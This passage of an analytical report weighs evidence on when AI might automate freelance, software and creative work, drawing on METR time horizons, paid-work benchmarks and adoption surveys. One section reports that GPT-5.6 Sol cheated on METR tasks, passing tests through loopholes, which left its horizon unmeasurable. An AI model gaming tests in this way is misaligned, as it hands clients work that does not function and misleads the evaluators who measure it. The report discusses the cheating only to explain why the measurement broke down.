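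The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all freelance jobs of five days or fewer. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would be far too weak a test, because a model with the same slope as Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of under 4 hours. An 80% horizon of 40 hours is a better stand-in. The clause also includes shorter jobs, and with that slope the model would succeed on 86% of 20-hour tasks, 90% of 10-hour tasks and 93% of 5-hour tasks. Some panelists would call that almost all, but others might want 95% even on the longest jobs, which would take nearly four more doublings of the horizon.

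### The series and its competing doubling times

These are some of METR's 50% horizons on the enlarged set of tasks. The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 table, and the last is Cotra's:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
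| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, so the mistake had little effect on the trend.

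METR's January table gives quite different doubling times depending on where the trend starts and which tasks METR used:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The length of task that AI can complete grows to 3.6 times its starting value in a year if it doubles every 196 days, the slower extreme, and to about 17 times if it doubles every 89 days, the faster extreme.

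Later estimates fall between them, at about four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UK's AISI cited a doubling time of 4.2 months in METR's data since late 2024. For its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI had estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two newer models then clearly beat that trend. AISI's estimate fell by nearly half in three months, so these figures are too unstable to be read to the nearest week.

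Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its collection of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. Higher estimates for recent models and lower estimates for early ones make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall.

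If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Fithian's result suggests, a small gain in ability is enough to move a model's horizon across that whole range. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already above it. Some of the rapid growth after 2023 may therefore also reflect only a small gain in ability. Fithian found difficulty close to linear elsewhere, so doublings beyond 30 minutes should be more comparable with one another.

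Errors in measuring how long humans take on the tasks seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that lengthens all task times by the same factor raises every model's horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

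Four months is probably the best single estimate of the doubling time since 2024, with seven months as a cautious alternative. The 89-day figure deserves less weight because it depends on few models, METR gave no interval for it, and it predates the March correction.

### When an 80% horizon would reach 40 hours

Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. From there to 40 hours is log₂(40 ÷ 3.1), or 3.7 doublings. The middle column of the table shows when that would happen at three constant rates. In the last column the target is a 95% horizon of 40 hours, on the assumption that newer models' curves have the same slope as that of Opus 4.5:

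| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches 40 hours | 95% horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | July 2028 | September 2030 |
| 12 months | January 2030 | November 2033 |
| Slowest rate that arrives by the end of 2030 | 15 months | 7.4 months |

Almost any plausible growth rate is fast enough to reach the 80% target by the end of 2030. Task length would have to double about 3.7 times in the just under 56 months between the Mythos measurement and that date, or about once every 15 months. AI would miss the target only if growth slowed to less than half its long-run rate since 2019 and stayed there.

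If the doubling time is four months, AI would still reach the 95% target two years before the deadline, but if it is seven months, AI would reach it only three months before. How strictly panelists interpret "almost all" could therefore matter as much as whether the pace since 2024 continues.

Uncertainty about the starting value matters less than either. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human workers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

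All these dates refer to METR's tasks, and a 40-hour freelance job may be harder than a METR task of the same length.

### Why METR can hardly measure the newest models

METR warns beside its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time (its 50% length), METR needs enough tasks near that length, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% length depends on a handful of results.

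This makes the estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise. The upper end of its interval is more than twelve times the lower end, a range of 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at the four-month doubling rate. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated.

The shortage of tasks comes from the study's design. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors explains that the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable when the best model's time horizon was under two hours.

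OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a second weakness in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The result then depended on what METR did with those runs, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13–11,400 hours) |
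| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that equals a year and a half of progress, and the difference comes entirely from one scoring rule. Excluding the runs removed data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

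METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for the scenarios, because a client who receives a program that passes its tests through a loophole doesn't have a working program. The rule can still underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly if the loophole had been closed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. A forecaster who read this as a slowdown would be relying on a figure that METR doesn't consider reliable.

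Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026. The tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

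### Are the tasks too tidy?

The November results are relevant to the oldest complaint about time horizons. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurement provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are so unlike real ones. He cites METR's own published list of how they differ. A program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes.

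METR accepts much of this. Its researchers found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Its main reply is that time horizons have shown similar exponential growth in other areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and the use of a computer's graphical interface, although the data for many of these areas were weaker than those for software. The horizons themselves were very different, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

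If AI's time horizon is shorter on messy work but grows at the same rate, AI would still reach the milestones, only later. For example, if a 40-hour freelance job is as hard as a METR task ten times as long, the 80% horizon would have to reach 400 hours, which takes 7 doublings from Mythos's value. That would happen in September 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, in June 2030 if it doubles every seven months, and not before 2033 if it doubles every year.

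Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Naam notes that METR had expected a gap, because a specialist can often do a task much faster than a generally skilled programmer, but estimates of that gap went only as high as tenfold.

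This is the most serious challenge to using METR's trend for the scenarios, though the comparison is imperfect. The longer horizons are extrapolated rather than measured, and employees choose what to give an AI system and know their own code and projects far better than an outside contractor would. Naam's more important claim is that the 80% task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, METR's trend can no longer be defended by replying that only the level differs. Five months of data from one company can't settle the question. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the task length would have to double about every seven months to reach 40 hours by the end of 2030.

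### Are the human comparison and the success rate right?

Witkin also objects that METR measured how long tasks take humans using a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. METR answers part of this by saying that the people it hires are professionals in the relevant fields. It concedes that their times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because they start each task without the background an employee would have. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

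That is a real limitation for most jobs, but the scenarios' software clauses are about freelance work, so a contractor who is new to the project is close to the right comparison. There is also an error in the other direction, because METR averages only successful attempts and so leaves out people who spent hours on a task and failed. ErnestScribbler found that including those attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the times for long tasks are too short relative to the others and the doubling time could be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

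In response to the concern that a 50% success rate is a low bar, METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and that it expects the same at higher rates. That is reasonable over several years but not for every new model. Opus 4.5, for example, set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

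A time horizon also doesn't measure the cost of the work, which the scenarios limit to a professional's salary. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to 3,300 dollars, enough to pay for 22 hours of a person's work at METR's assumed rate of 150 dollars an hour. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, and developers have since released stronger models.

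## Tests on paid work

A program can check nearly every task behind METR's time horizons, but a freelance client has to open the files, compare them with the brief and decide whether to pay. Several research groups have tested AI in ways closer to that decision, with results ranging from pass rates under 3% to near parity with professionals.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. This length is between the 8 hours in the slow scenario's software clause and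 the five days in the moderate scenario's.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI system's files with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the AI version meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The team first tried detailed checklists, but design work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

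The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were crude. Evaluators found 36% of deliverables incomplete and 18% corrupted or in unusable formats. The failures included an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

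Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the latest results to July 2026. The Center for AI Safety reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval, but with 240 projects, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best systems of late 2026 probably do better.

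Not all of the sixfold increase comes from better models. In the first test, the budget was 30 dollars per project. By July 2026 the limit was 50 dollars for most models and 150 for Fable 5, and the harness included a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable until the first agent had fixed it. As with the harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the higher rate is a fair measure of capability but exaggerates how fast the models themselves improved.

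The odds of success multiplied by 7.3 between the two dates, which are about nine months apart. If they did so again every nine months, the automation rate would be 58% in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028. Two data points from different harnesses are a poor basis for a forecast, but this rough extrapolation shows that a rate of 16% in 2026 is compatible with "almost all" well before the end of 2030.

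Human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate on four older models. The judge then ranked the models nearly correctly, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. For example, when GPT-5.5 redesigned a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly depicted was crude and untextured. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, which AI systems still do badly.

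### Professional tasks graded blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* gave a much more favourable picture in the same month as the first Remote Labor Index results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and 220 of the tasks are public. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score depends on how often the model wins or ties. The best models were already "approaching industry experts" in quality, and scores had been rising roughly linearly.

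AI nearly matched experts on one test but failed at least 97% of projects on the other, mostly because the tests cover different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of particular kinds of task shared by many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own index consists of whole projects, many of which need video, drawings or 3D models. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both tests are still tidier than a whole job.

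GDPval has become harder to follow over time. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that in November 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. A gain between two models on a private test doesn't measure how often either one matches a professional.

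Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, and reports Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Opus 5, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Because the ratings only compare models with each other, a client might still reject the work of both.

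*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on text-based work. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI results on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. The study found continuous improvement across many tasks at once and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. The top Remote Labor Index score doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which may therefore partly reflect steady gains that made many deliverables good enough for a client to accept.

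### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI can use a desktop computer to do long pieces of office work. It has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) puts the average at more than 250 steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. Programs check most of the work, and AI models determine 11.5% of the score.

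An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from a mistake will complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 8% of 250-step tasks. Real agents notice and correct some errors, so their success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

Two published scores on OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% for one model and a later 72.6% for another, follow different scoring rules, so the gap between them does not by itself show a leap in ability. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines both rules. Binary accuracy, used for the 20.6% score, counts a task only if its final score is a full 1. Partial accuracy, used for the 72.6% score, averages the scores of all tasks, so a model that does most of a task and then fails still gets most of the points.

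The two can't be converted into each other without knowing how much credit each model earned on the tasks it didn't finish. The table shows how much depends on that unknown:

| Average credit on unfinished tasks | Partial-credit score of the model that completed 20.6% | Share of tasks completed by the model that scored 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 61% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 65% | 72% | 22% |

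The later model completes three times as many tasks as the earlier one in the first row, but the two are practically equal in the last row.

Another test publishes both scores for the same models. Agents' Last Exam, in the version that Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* presents, has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of professional work:

| Model | Tasks passed | Partial-credit score | Implied credit on tasks not passed |
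|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |

The last column assumes that a passed task earns full marks. Partial credit adds about 30 percentage points to the scores and changes the ranking, because Opus 5.5 passed one more task than Astra but scored lower. If unfinished tasks on OSWorld 2.0 earn a similar 50% to 58%, the model that scored 72.6% completed between 35% and 45% of all tasks. That would be about twice 20.6%, which is substantial progress but much less than the raw figures suggest.

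Harnesses also differ. Most of OSWorld 2.0's official baseline systems only click and type on the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness lets its agent run commands and scripts on the same machine.

Full completion is the relevant measure for the scenarios' clauses, because a client who commissions a website needs a finished one. Partial credit is more useful for measuring pace while models can still finish few projects.

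### METR's trials with software developers

In 2025, METR measured whether AI makes people faster. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI (*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, 2026). The developers were working on their own software projects. With the AI tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer (Willison, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They believed that AI had sped them up, which is a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions.

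The result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest. If she submits only the tasks in the second group, the trial will show a saving of 5%. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to define.

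*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR did not present another circulating figure, 18%, as a finding. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

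Even a perfect trial of this kind would be only indirect evidence for the software clauses, because it would measure how much AI helps a person who already knows the project well, while the clauses concern whether AI can do the job. An AI system might complete a stranger's freelance job and still be of little help to a programmer working on code they wrote themselves.

### Why the tests disagree with each other and with time horizons

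On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take people longer, whereas time horizons assume that they fall. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons from it. AI takes minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Across a mixture of freelance jobs, whether AI succeeds depends more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person.

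Results also depend on what a model has to deliver. A freelance project may require a dozen files that are consistent with one another and in the right formats, and a single bad file can make the whole project fail. Legal tests can be equally strict. On Harvey LAB-AA, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets zero on the main measure.

Messy inputs add to the difficulty. The designer on the bathroom project had to work out how a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements fit together. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* lists similar problems on OSWorld 2.0, where agents lose track of constraints, forget information they found earlier or fail to check the final result.

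Clients also want things they don't write down. The Remote Labor Index is comparatively easy for AI in this respect, since it includes only projects whose brief and files contain enough information and that don't require talking to the client. But the briefs still leave professional standards unstated. Fable 5 replaced the stone in a client's engagement ring as instructed, but the prongs that hold it looked like low-effort work. Much more goes unstated inside an office, which may help explain the poor results on Epoch AI's own work reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

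The scenarios' cost condition can change the result again. Fable 5's limit of $150 per project is below the median project price of $200, so most accepted deliverables were probably cheap enough, but a $100 logo that cost $150 to generate wouldn't count. Counting failures, a client who gave every project to Fable 5 could spend up to about $950 on computing for each acceptable result at its 15.8% success rate, compared with an average human price of $633. The client would also have to sort the acceptable results from the rest. Prices are falling quickly, though. OpenAI puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable 5.2's.

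### The software clauses

The slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of 8-hour freelance software jobs. The Remote Labor Index can't show whether AI meets this requirement, because most of its projects aren't software and it leaves out back-end development, the part of software that users don't see. AI's overall success rate on the index is well below half. But even in 2025, AI did well on projects that needed only code, such as interactive data visualisations, and often failed on games and websites, where it had to check how the result looked and behaved. Together with the time horizons, these results make it likely that AI meets the requirement for well-specified jobs that consist mainly of code. It is still unclear whether AI meets it for a random sample of freelance software jobs.

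The moderate clause, which covers almost all jobs of five days or fewer, has no such support. The best model on Agents' Last Exam passes fewer than half of the tasks, and reliability is a further obstacle. OpenAI reports that on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five. If every question were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of 91% per attempt, so someone would still need to check the work.

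### Fiction and music

The Remote Labor Index provides only limited evidence on the creative clauses. Most of the early successes were creative tasks, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the accompaniment, and designing logos and advertisements. These are parts of a production, and a system that can clean up a vocal track may be unable to write a good song. The evaluators also knew which deliverable was the human's, so bias for or against AI could have affected their verdicts.

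Blind comparisons remove that prejudice, and for music they can almost exactly match the slow scenario, in which blind listeners rate a 3-minute AI song equal to a major-label release of 2025. The human songs must be major-label releases, not amateur recordings. If a person picks the best of a hundred AI songs, the ratings partly reflect that person's talent. Listeners must also rate the songs' quality, because failing to tell which song is AI-made doesn't mean they find the two equally good.

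Short samples are much weaker evidence for the higher clauses. A 500-word passage is half a per cent of the 100,000-word novel in the moderate scenario, and it doesn't test whether a plot holds together or a character stays recognisable over 300 pages. AI had trouble with consistency on much smaller projects in 2025, when evaluators saw the same house look different from one 3D view to the next. An album equal to a Grammy winner also needs songs that belong together, which a blind test of single tracks wouldn't measure.

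Opinions of AI prose were still poor in late 2026. Zvi, in *AI #196*, calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, though this is one demanding reader's view and not a blind test. The slow scenario requires only a "respectable" short story, and AI's good results on written professional tasks make it plausible that the best models can write one. The evidence for a 3-minute song at major-label level is thinner, since editing and mixing are different skills from composing. Nothing in these tests supports the clauses about publishable novels, prize-winning books or whole albums.

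## Deployment records: use, revenue, output, jobs and vehicles

Deployment records show what people and firms pay for and keep using, whereas judges in tests of paid work have to imagine what a client would accept. Continued use is much stronger evidence that AI can do a task than lack of use is evidence that it can't.

If thousands of firms let AI do some kind of work for years without checking the results, AI can almost certainly do that work. Low use is weaker evidence that AI can't do the work, because price, regulation and habit can also keep use low. Suppose, with invented figures, that wide unsupervised use within two years is 30% likely if AI can do the work and 1% likely if it can't. Such use would then favour the conclusion that AI can do the work by 30 to 1, while its absence would favour the opposite conclusion by only 99 to 70, or 1.4 to 1. Low use becomes stronger evidence as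 time passes. If a cheap and legal system has been on sale long enough to raise the 30% to 90%, with the 1% unchanged, the absence of wide use favours the conclusion that AI can't do the work by about 10 to 1.

Use in which a person checks every result is much weaker evidence, and most current use seems to be like this. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, described in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, half of workers at small businesses used AI at work. Only 6% of those users, about 3% of all workers surveyed, automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

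### Slow diffusion and fast uptake

The best-known case for slow diffusion comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path of a technology into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. For language models, the invention is the model and the innovation is a product such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps, and in the adaptation stage people change how they work. He sees a large gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

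Each stage has its own maximum speed, since firms must reorganise and laws and norms must change. The whole process could therefore take decades, as it has for other powerful technologies. A forecaster can accept this and still expect the rapid scenario, because the scenarios don't require adoption.

Another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does concern capability. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they think technical progress itself depends on feedback from real use. It contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption will also slow the growth of capability. The gains in mathematics and code during 2026 count against this view, because a program can check the answers and developers need not wait for customers. The view is more convincing for work where mistakes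 appear only in real use, such as serving customers, treating patients or driving on wet roads.

The usual reply is that uptake has been fast. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that workers adopted generative AI as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, and that overall adoption was faster than for either the computer or the internet. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

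The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a new user needed only a web browser, whereas the first users of personal computers had to buy a computer. It also covers only first use, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to go quickly. The same St. Louis Fed data show that use is still shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of work tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them.

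Capability explains only part of this pattern. Common measures of how well AI suits an occupation predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis Fed's economists mention privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work. Privacy rules are unrelated to capability, but the concern about errors might be related, because a system that makes more mistakes than a secretary would fail the scenarios' reliability condition. Experience also matters, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

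### Assisted hours

LEAP asks its panel what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The figure comes from a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Workers who used AI in the previous week report how many days they used it and roughly how long, choosing from under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). These ranges give a lower and an upper bound on assisted hours, and the published figure is the midpoint.

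The range is wide, with bounds of 1.6% and 6.6% for November 2024 and a midpoint of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's forecasters had seen an earlier estimate of 2%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times that estimate, but it is less than five times the revised midpoint.

The share had reached 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. It will be about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, or about 23% if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The forecast of 18% falls between the two and still looks reasonable. In computer and mathematical jobs, the share rose from 9.2% to 15.1%, despite falling in two quarters of 2025.

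Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours over about the same period. Dividing savings by assisted hours gives about 23 minutes saved per assisted hour at the start and 21 at the end. AI systems became far more capable in those eighteen months, yet the reported saving per assisted hour did not grow. This is weak evidence that better models made no difference, because new users may have less suitable tasks and METR's first developer trial showed that people can badly misjudge such savings.

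The survey has a more basic limitation for the higher scenarios because it counts only hours in which a worker uses AI. If a firm hands a whole job to an AI system, no worker reports those hours, and the AI-assisted share of hours could fall as automation grows.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It has changed the question twice, as Willison documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026):

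| Period | What the question covers | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2025 | AI used "in producing goods or services" | about 9% in mid-2025 |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI used "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From the survey of 19 October 2026 | The same, but with AI renamed "Super Intelligence or SI" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The first figure comes from a Federal Reserve (2026) note, and the rest from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Census series. Most or all of the apparent doubling in late 2025 came from the broader question. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months is real growth, because the question's wording stayed the same.

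The second change followed a presidential order to rename AI in government documents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after the change, while "yes" answers fell slightly. Nobody has established that the new name caused these shifts. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the slight fall in "yes" answers overall doesn't show that AI use declined.

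Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old Census question that the share of US workers at firms using AI had fallen to 11%, and described demand as "surprisingly flimsy". Growth over the following year was evidence against that reading.

Surveys also disagree because they count different things. For late 2025, TechInformed lists 18% of firms using AI, 41% of workers using generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force employed at firms that had adopted AI. Counting each firm equally gives a low figure because most firms are small, and small firms are less likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

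Firms have become good at predicting their own near-term AI use. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TechInformed report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In 2023, firms had expected much faster growth than occurred.

None of these numbers shows how much work AI does inside a firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports similar results for August 2026 from a survey of 2,473 small-business owners from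 a Goldman Sachs training programme. In that survey, 86% of the owners used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% of the users reported no change in their workforce because of it.

### Revenue

A payment is better evidence than a yes in a survey, because the buyer gives something up. But it is hard to find out how much AI companies earn. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed 20 billion dollars in 2025. The higher figures for 2026 come from unnamed sources. Axios reported nearly 70 billion for OpenAI in late September, and Reuters reported over 65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Companies seeking investors have reasons to let high numbers circulate, so the 2026 figures deserve more caution than the 2025 one. Still, modest errors could not explain growth this large.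 When Mint wrote about flimsy demand, it put the whole industry's AI revenue at only about 50 billion dollars a year.

Spending data from Ramp, a payments platform with more than 85,000 US business customers, show who is buying. Inc. Russia reports these figures for October 2026:

| Firms in Ramp's data | Monthly AI spending per employee |
|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | about $801 |
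| Top 1% | $10,200 |

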